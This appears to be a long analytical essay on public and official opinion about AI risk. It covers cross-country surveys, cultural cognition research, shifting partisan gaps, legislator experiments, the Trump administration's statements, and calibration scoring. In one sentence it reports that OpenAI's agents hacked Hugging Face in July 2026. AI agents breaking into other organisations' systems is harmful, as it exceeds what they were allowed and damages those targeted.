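Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. The AI Index draws on a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries that the polling firm Ipsos ran in March and April 2025. In the survey, 59 percent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier, and 52 percent said that these products made them nervous, so many people must have agreed with both. In the United States, 67 percent expected AI to eliminate jobs, while in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India more than 60 percent expected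 it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

People can expect AI to change their lives without being anxious about it. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 percent of people thought AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, and people there were more excited than nervous. British opinion is closer to American opinion. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) found that 41 percent of 2,000 people were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity.

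Trust in government may be part of the explanation. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the Ipsos survey, compared with 81 percent in Singapore. But in a Pew survey the same spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*. Differences between the two samples may explain part of the gap between the American figures. Ipsos's averages should also be read with some caution, because online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population.

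## Political identity and cultural worldview

A national average can stay level while the opinions of different groups diverge. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but not among conservatives, although both were exposed to the same news. One explanation is that people judge a danger partly by whether acknowledging it would support or undermine the kind of society they want.

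### Worldviews and danger

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that communities single out the dangers that threaten their way of life and pay less attention to the rest. They sorted ways of life by how far rank and rules should decide what a person may do, and how far a group should look after its members and make demands on them.

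Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, later turned these questions into two survey scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. People agree or disagree with statements such as that the government interferes too much in everyday life, or that society would be better off if wealth were more equal. Kahan calls the influence of these values on people's beliefs about risk "cultural cognition".

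Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) explain in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people find it easier to believe that behavior they admire is good for society, and that behavior they despise is dangerous, than the reverse. If an individualist accepts that a factory is poisoning a river, she may also have to accept limits on markets, so she tends to doubt the claim. An egalitarian who already resents industry for creating inequality tends to believe it, and both think they are just looking at the evidence.

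### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, was well suited to testing this theory because few people had an opinion about it. More than 80 percent of the Americans in the study had heard little or nothing about it. Polls had found that the people who knew most about nanotechnology liked it most, and many observers expected support to grow as more people learned about it.

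In December 2006, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,862 American adults and measured their worldviews with 12 statements about hierarchy and 18 about individualism. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so people also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as particles that harm people who breathe them in. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The team compared separate groups because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer to seem open-minded.

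| Worldview | Description only | Description plus benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Without the extra paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favorable than hierarchical individualists. When the extra paragraphs were included, hierarchical individualists were more favorable by 0.24 points. The overall average hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

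The experiment also gives reason to doubt that knowing about a technology makes people like it. Among participants who read only the description, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the others. But the familiar participants were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. Individualists seem to have been more likely both to read about new technology and to like it.

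### Objections to the theory

The experiment's shifts were small. If the four worldviews were about equally common, only about 90 people of each type read the extra paragraphs. Assuming that answers typically varied by about 0.9 points, the 0.32-point swing between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians is only about twice its standard error. The team also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. The experiment has no well-known large replication.

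Related studies have had mixed results. Kahan and his colleagues reported in another experiment that people who were good with numbers were the most likely to misread data that contradicted their politics. Emil Persson and his colleagues ran a larger, preregistered replication and did not find that skill with numbers widened the political gap in how people read the data. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 people corrections of politicians' false claims on 52 issues. They found almost no cases in which a correction strengthened the false belief, even when the correction was unwelcome. People with opposing politics often shift their views in the same direction when they see the same facts, even if their views remain far apart.

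The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that Kahan's scales measure political ideology more than culture. If so, individualism and opposition to regulation are linked partly because the two measures capture the same opinion. The scales also leave out fatalism, one of the four worldviews in Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. Sarah Dryhurst and her colleagues found that the statements about individualism formed a much less consistent scale in Japan, South Korea and Mexico than in Britain and the United States.

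The hardest objection to answer is that people's views can diverge without any bias, because they trust different sources. Suppose two readers both think there is a 50 percent chance that nanotechnology is safe, and each reads one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks. A paragraph doubles the odds of the conclusion it supports for a reader who trusts it, but multiplies them by only 1.2 for a reader who is wary of it. One reader remembers many scares that came to nothing, so she trusts the paragraph on benefits and is wary of the one on risks. Her odds that nanotechnology is safe become 2 / 1.2, or a 62.5 percent chance. The other remembers asbestos, does the reverse and ends at 37.5 percent, although both have followed Bayes' rule correctly.

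James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar point about climate change in 2019. They argued that most studies can't distinguish people who are protecting their identity from people who want the truth but disagree about whom to believe. The difference matters because people who want the truth might listen to a source they trust more, while people protecting an identity might not.

### Does AI fit the pattern?

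The closest test for AI is a May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022). The researchers adapted Kahan's statements on individualism and equality and added scales for dislike of risk and suspicion of new technology. Individualists were more favorable to the use of AI, as cultural cognition predicts, but so were egalitarians, contrary to its prediction. The researchers suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

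A model that included the four values explained 20.1 percent of the variation in support for government regulation of AI, compared with 8.4 percent for a model that did not link values to attitudes. The difference probably overstates the role of culture, because one of the statements about technology, "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", is close to a question about AI itself. The survey also found that conservatives were less supportive of both using AI and regulating it.

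Politics seems to explain little about who is alarmed by AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group (42.8 percent) was mostly very concerned about problems such as misuse of personal data and lost jobs, and another 29.1 percent was extremely concerned about nearly all of them. The odds of being in the extremely concerned group instead of the very concerned one were 1.20 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but each step toward conservatism multiplied these odds by 0.90. For a Republican two steps more conservative than a Democrat, the two effects nearly cancel (1.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.97). Party, ideology, age, race, income and the other characteristics together predicted people's groups only slightly better than chance (pseudo-R²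 of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement).

Rafe and colleagues see support for a cultural theory of risk in their finding that the people most alarmed about AI also saw more danger on the roads, but they did not measure worldviews. People who worry about everything, or who tend to choose extreme answers on a scale, would produce the same pattern.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, but people on the left and right did not detectably differ. The analysis combined countries where "left" and "right" mean different things, such as China and the United States, so it could have missed a divide within one of them.

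Politics may have more influence through trust. In a 2023 American survey, people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, so this support could change after an election. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation.

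AI may fit the pattern poorly because each worldview gives people reasons to go either way. An egalitarian who distrusts AI companies has reason both to fear what they are building and to doubt their claims about its power. An individualist may dislike both limits on business and AI surveillance. Nuclear power created fewer such conflicts because its opponents usually accepted that reactors worked.

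### Party lines that keep moving

Americans' views of AI scientists are not yet clearly partisan. A 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article by Dror Walter and colleagues compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, especially on prudence, which includes whether their work has unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists were less politically divided than opinions of climate scientists. Warnings from AI scientists therefore meet some doubt in both parties, and reassurances might too.

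Party differences in attitudes to AI have changed direction within a few years. In a 2018 survey reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans of similar age, education and income did. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, but found no difference in 2025. By October 2026, in the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast.

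| Year | What people were asked | Party difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Support for developing AI | Democrats 0.20 standard deviations higher | GovAI |
| 2021 and 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI | Republicans about 15 points higher | Tech Brew |
| 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | Tech Brew |
| 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats about three-quarters, Republicans about half | Fortune |

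The questions differ, so the table can't show exactly how far either party moved. In the 2026 poll, Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and some may have rejected "too fast" for that reason without feeling any safer. But deep values change slowly, so a party gap that reverses in less than a decade is more likely to follow events and leaders than worldviews. The president's influence on followers explains much of the reversal.

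Democrats and Republicans still broadly agree on the most basic goals. In the 2026 poll, most people in each party wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, and few Americans thought one party would handle AI better than the other. Engagious found that its script in favor of safety rules worked with conservative and liberal men and women.

### What experts actually disagree about

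If people disagreed about AI because of their values, better evidence would do little to settle their disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of these disagreements in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind each one. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

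For existential risk, the team paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for where the arguments in each pair diverged. The table compares how often each kind of premise was the root of the disagreement with the frequency expected from how common that kind was.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
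| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgment | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will develop and whether people can recover from its mistakes. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to develop defenses. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep changing themselves and that there will be no second chance after a failure.

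Forecasts accounted for an even larger share of root disagreements in the debate about jobs, at 47.8 percent. The debate about AI companions depended more on values. Its main question is whether a relationship with a machine counts as a real one, and measuring loneliness can't settle that. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman argued that contact with real people is better, but this doesn't contradict another guest's evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness.

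These results give some reason to think that evidence could still matter. Forecasts about the speed of AI progress turn out right or wrong in public, and researchers can test many claims about cause and effect. Someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects it to advance quickly can agree now on what evidence in two years would show each of them to be wrong.

Values may still matter despite these results. Cultural cognition theory holds that values shape beliefs about facts, so it also predicts that people will argue about forecasts and causes. Values can easily influence forecasts because nobody can check the forecasts yet. Speakers may also leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers implicit premises, and that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts. But the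 experts in that project hardly converged, so identifying the source of their disagreement did not resolve it. Podcast guests are also a poor guide to voters, who rarely have to defend their views at length.

### When a claim becomes a badge

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts could harden into disputes about identity. People would then repeat skeptical claims to show which side they are on, and giving up those claims would feel like disloyalty.

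On the left, the skeptical claim most likely to become a badge of political identity is that AI is corporate hype. It fits an existing suspicion of big business, and people who concede that the products work may feel they are advertising for the companies. On the right, the most likely claim is that the danger is a hoax, the word President Trump has used for both climate change and the risks of AI. It fits an existing suspicion of regulators and of experts who ask for more power. Tying either claim to political identity would discourage people from updating their beliefs about AI, but the two claims would lead to different policies. A voter who thinks AI is hype might still want strict rules on how companies use it, while one who thinks the danger is a hoax would probably want fewer rules.

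A wide party gap on a factual question about AI capability, such as whether AI can write working software, would be the clearest sign that views on capability have become a marker of political identity. People's values give them no good reason to answer such a question differently. Pollsters have mostly published party differences on worry and policy, where people can reasonably disagree, so the party gap over whether AI is moving too fast is not enough to show that political identity shapes views on capability.

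Another sign would be a gap that is widest among the people who follow the subject most closely. In 2012, Kahan and his colleagues found that the most scientifically literate Americans were also the most divided by worldview over climate change. A third sign would be a widely reported incident or breakthrough that changed minds in only one party. Group loyalty would be a plausible reason, although the parties' different news sources could also be responsible.

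Some people may repeat a claim about AI to show their political identity without believing it. Markus Prior and his colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans gave more similar answers to factual questions about the economy when they were paid for correct answers. Pollsters could also pay for correct answers to questions about AI. If the gap between the parties shrank, much of it would be a show of party loyalty. If the gap remained, the parties would really hold different beliefs about what AI can do.

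## How lawmakers and officials respond

Politicians hear the same stories about AI as voters do, and they also hear from lobbyists, think tanks and companies that want something from them. They have less help judging what they hear than they used to. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980. Congress's research agencies have shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

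### An email to every state legislature

In the largest experiment on politicians and AI, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what gets politicians' attention. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some emails also contained a story, some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, for comparison, contained only background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics and society. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match.

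An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story, fact sheet or website, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones in both parties. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

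Those percentages are relative to engagement with the background email. If a hypothetical 10 in 100 offices engaged with that email, then 12.8 in 100 engaged with expert information and 13.4 with a story. With roughly 2,450 offices receiving each type, the standard error of that 0.6-point gap would be about one point, so the gap is no evidence that stories draw more engagement than expert information.

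A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, was curious. The experiment did not measure what legislators came to believe about AI or how they later voted. Some of the gain may also come from the links themselves, since a story is more tempting to open than an organization's website. None of the emails made a skeptical case, so the results don't show whether "AI is overhyped" would attract legislators or give them a reason to delete the message. The closest was the Williams story, about a system that identified the wrong man. Legislators apparently don't need to think AI is powerful to take an interest in its harms.

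### Agreed on the risks, divided on the rules

Surveys measure officials' views more directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The figures are dated, but they allow a comparison of views before and after ChatGPT's release, which few other surveys of officials offer.

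Among the officials surveyed, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Both changes are well outside the margin of error, which is about six points for the difference between two samples of this size. The survey questions were about AI's effects and not its abilities, so the results cannot show whether ChatGPT led officials to want more rules by raising their beliefs about AI's capability. The team also accepts that other events could have contributed. Fifty-two percent of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

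Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, followed the email experiment with a survey of state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2 percent replied, a total of 129 people from 44 states. The table compares some of their answers with those of the local officials.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern (state, 2021–22) | 76% | 70% | Jacobson and colleagues |
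| Prefer formal government regulation of AI (state, 2021–22) | 67% | 38% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Government should regulate AI (local, 2022) | 75% | 43% | Hatz and colleagues |
| Government should regulate AI (local, 2023) | 84% | 68% | Hatz and colleagues |

The state sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A 6-point gap in a sample that small could easily be due to chance, but the true gap could also be much larger. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, at least among legislators interested enough to reply. Among local officials too, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about what AI would do and disagreed more about policy.

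The parties were divided over regulating AI before officials in Washington began calling its dangers imaginary. Jacobson and colleagues examined four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 to learn what turned a shared worry into a partisan fight. They identify four triggers: how politicians define the problem, which remedy they propose, who testifies, and which older political fight the bill resembles.

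Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial is an example of the first trigger. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. A Republican legislator denied that it was, and a representative of the state's defense lawyers called the technology's flaws "a theoretical potential problem". The sponsor, also a Republican, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. The legislature dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the requirement to open them to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

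The trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was one of the bill's strongest supporters. People can have a financial motive for publicizing AI's faults, just as AI companies may have one for advertising its power.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition that won some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the second bill also regulated police and schools instead of a private industry. All four laws in the study passed, so the study can't show how often the same triggers caused a bill to fail.

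### Congress sorts itself

The House of Representatives set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in 2024, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Two years later, a journalist at the news organization NOTUS used public statements and bills to classify 256 members of Congress, just under half the total, as "positive", "critical" or "mixed" on AI. According to the resulting article, *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of each party held the other party's majority view.

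The sorting probably exaggerates the divide over AI itself. A member who sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards would likely count as critical, and one who argued for deregulation would likely count as positive. A Republican who feared AI but disliked federal rules could therefore be counted as positive. The journalist also asked every member to check the result. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after anxious calls and messages from their offices, which suggests that these members do not want to be known for opposing AI. The database also does not record whether "critical" members think AI is too strong or too weak.

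Congressional aides seem less attached to the positions of party leaders. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 57 percent of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI, when the White House wanted to block state rules. The summary gives no sample size.

Officials can also form their own view of AI by using it. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 (Hawkins 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). Using a chatbot for research gives an official some evidence about its abilities, but little about whether companies can control more powerful systems.

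### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required safety testing, on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, describing a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favorable rules. Vance and Sacks were both making versions of the "sales pitch" claim.

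The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 gave officials a second argument. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported that Sacks had declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong in a long post on X. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted the post, which argues roughly as follows:

1. The doomers predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI would improve itself and leave all the others behind.
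2. Instead, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another.
3. Models still could not set their own goals, and people had to prompt them and check their work.
4. So the doomers were wrong, and predictions of huge job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks praised the improvement in the models, conceded that the situation could change, and did not say that progress had stopped. The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed Sacks's post, was pleased with GPT-5.

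The second step is good evidence that no company had taken a commanding lead by August 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because models would also look evenly matched before one of them began to improve itself. The conclusion is also broader than the evidence supports, since many warnings do not depend on one company winning. Competition among companies did not prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face in July 2026, and it could make matters worse if each company hurries to keep up.

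Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The blog post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* objects that "imminent" usually refers to a narrow window, yet people then make policy as if AGI were decades away. If AGI fails to arrive by 2027, that would disprove a forecast of 2027 but not one of 2032.

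After the botched launch of GPT-5, the LessWrong post *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* warned that Washington could get "a very false impression of a lack of AI progress" and make poor decisions as a result. The title refers to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had, in the post's view, provoked an overreaction in the opposite direction.

Policy moved the way the post feared, but it was already moving that way before GPT-5, so the timing does not show that the launch made a difference. In December 2025 Trump signed an order weakening state rules on AI. The next month Sacks told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the doomer mindset was a "self-inflicted injury", and that 1,200 different state laws could cause the United States to lose the AI race (Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

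### A hoax bigger than the Industrial Revolution

In spring 2026, Anthropic's new AI model, Mythos, prompted government action that warnings had not. It was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed giving more companies access to it. Officials also discussed having the government review powerful models before release, an idea they had mocked when the Biden administration pursued it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, and in June Trump signed an order providing for some oversight.

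Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, and chief executives called for a slowdown. On September 13 Trump blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", though he accepted that some regulation was necessary (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

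Trump combines hype about AI's capabilities with a denial of its dangers. At the United Nations on September 22, he refused to stifle "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and proposed calling it "super intelligence" (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). In the simple model, he assigns a high chance to AI becoming capable and a very low chance to it causing harm if it does. This position differs from the view that AI only predicts text or has stalled, and evidence of AI's growing power would not refute his position.

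Over the following weeks Trump became more accommodating, then less so. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a week after AI executives signed a voluntary accord to police themselves (ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026)). The task force was meant to keep America in the lead and protect its people, but Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)).

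In an interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Eleven days later he told Asia-Pacific leaders in China that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled AI (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

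The strongest proposal on the other side is also based on a belief in AI's power. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Sanders and Trump could describe AI's future abilities in nearly the same way, but they want opposite policies. Sanders has said that AI is not inherently bad and that the question is who controls it and for what purpose.

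Most of Congress falls between them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). In September, after the cyberattacks, members of both parties were floating proposals on the loss of control over advanced models (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

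### Persuasion or justification

Skeptical claims might change officials' minds about AI, or officials who already oppose regulation might cite the claims to justify their position. In either case, officials who repeat the claims would tend to oppose regulation.

For the most senior officials, the second explanation fits better. Trump revoked the Biden order seven months before GPT-5 came out, and Republican legislators already preferred lighter rules in 2021. The administration's reasons have also changed more than its conclusion. Vance suggested that companies ask for regulation because it would help them against competitors, while Trump asked why an industry's leaders would call for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These claims contradict each other if they are about the same rules, but both men were arguing against regulation. The argument about China has been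 more constant, and it makes sense only if AI is powerful.

Some evidence also supports the first explanation. Mythos evidently changed some officials' minds about testing models before release, and local officials became much more favorable to regulation after ChatGPT came out. But both cases involved new systems that people could try or watch experts try, so neither shows that a commentator's claim can have the same effect. Such claims may matter little to officials with firm views and more to the many who have none. An official who already wanted to weaken state laws might still have felt safer doing so after reading that the doomers were wrong.

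Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same officials, before and after a major AI release, what AI can do and what rules they want. If beliefs about capability drive policy views, the officials whose beliefs about capability changed most should also change their policy views most. If officials only use claims about capability to justify positions they already hold, opponents of regulation should replace a refuted claim with another and still oppose regulation.

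Another test is whether officials apply a claim where it is inconvenient. Someone who thinks powerful AI is far off should worry less about China getting advanced chips. Sacks was partly consistent, since Platformer reports that he wanted looser controls on exporting them, though he also feared losing the race. The administration as a whole was less consistent. Days before Trump's speech in November, it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). That would be odd if it thought AI was overhyped, although it fits Trump's own view that AI is powerful and safe in American hands.

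The best evidence would come from an experiment on legislators. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes one he ran while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met with about 75 legislators, and randomly chose which of them received information about a bill. He could then compare the positions of legislators who were briefed with those of legislators who were not.

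A researcher could do the same with AI by giving some legislators evidence that AI has fallen short of its promises and others evidence of rapid progress, then tracking their beliefs, speeches and votes. If the claims persuade legislators, their votes should change along with their beliefs. If the claims only give them reasons for positions they already hold, opponents of regulation would cite the skeptical evidence in speeches, but votes would stay the same. Lawmakers also take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so briefed legislators would pass on what they had learned and shrink the difference between the two groups. Giving everyone in a legislature the same evidence would avoid this, but the study would need many states.

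### What followers hear

Officials' claims can influence people who trust them, whatever the officials' reasons for making them. Political scientists call such a statement an *elite cue*, a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that followers use to form an opinion on an issue. A voter who has never thought about AI can use the cue as a shortcut, adopting the official's view without following the argument for it, or even when no argument is given.

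Trump's posts in September gave his supporters unusually clear cues about AI risk. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking that fear. Supporters who already reject those three as hoaxes or plots against the president learn from the grouping to regard fear of AI the same way. The week before, Sacks and the other hosts of his podcast had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election.

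Experiments show how strong party cues can be. In a 2003 study by Geoffrey Cohen, students supported a generous or a harsh welfare policy depending largely on which party they were told backed it, and they did not think the party had influenced them. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus found in 2013 that people followed the stronger argument when the parties were not far apart on an issue, but followed their own party when told the parties were polarized, whether its argument was strong or weak. The growing divide in Congress over AI therefore matters for public understanding, because voters had more reason to listen to the arguments when both parties had members on each side.

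Lawmakers also respond to cues. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a Republican, called the president the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI. Both identify Trump as the source of the signal, though these are only two people's opinions and Magaziner has a partisan reason for his.

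Cues from political leaders have limits, particularly where people have experience of their own. Trump still supports data centers, but candidates of both parties have been distancing themselves from them, and voters in both parties mostly oppose having one built nearby. People can't check claims about extinction against their own experience the way they can check claims about data centers against their electricity bills. That may be one reason YouGov found that concern about extinction has risen among liberals since 2023 but stayed flat among conservatives, though most of that period came before Trump called it a hoax.

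Because Trump has contradicted himself, researchers can test the effect of his statements about AI without deceiving anyone. In a 2019 study, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used his inconsistency to tell some Americans that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. In November 2026 he said both that he did not mind guardrails and that he would resist rules that stifle AI. An experimenter could show each statement to a random half of a Republican sample, then ask what AI can do, how dangerous it is, and whether the government should regulate it. If only the answers about regulation differed between the two groups, the statements would have changed the policy people support without changing what they believe about AI.

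## Teaching the public what AI can and cannot do

A voter who takes a party leader's word on AI may be right, but only by luck. Public education should give people better reasons for their beliefs. A lesson about AI's abilities succeeds if it brings people closer to the truth, whether that leaves them calmer or more worried. A teacher who judges the lesson by how worried the class is afterwards is assuming she already knows how worried people ought to be.

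People also need to know how confident to be in their judgments. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the usual example, given in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), someone who reports 70 percent confidence across a set of judgments should be right about 70 percent of the time.

### Scoring beliefs about AI

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that works just as well for beliefs about AI. People state a probability that each of several statements is true. The score is the average squared gap between those probabilities and the facts, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

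Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose four people judge five statements, three true and two false.

| Statement | Truth | Doubts everything | Believes everything | Admits ignorance | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has reached gold-medal level in the world finals of a student programming contest | True | 20% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
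| AI has solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the typical person | True | 20% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| AI has helped make computer-checked progress on a famous problem about fluid flow | True | 20% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| The best AI models never get an easy question about a picture wrong | False | 20% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| A model that gets a question right once will get it right every time | False | 20% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
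| **Brier score** | | **0.40** | **0.33** | **0.25** | **0.04** |

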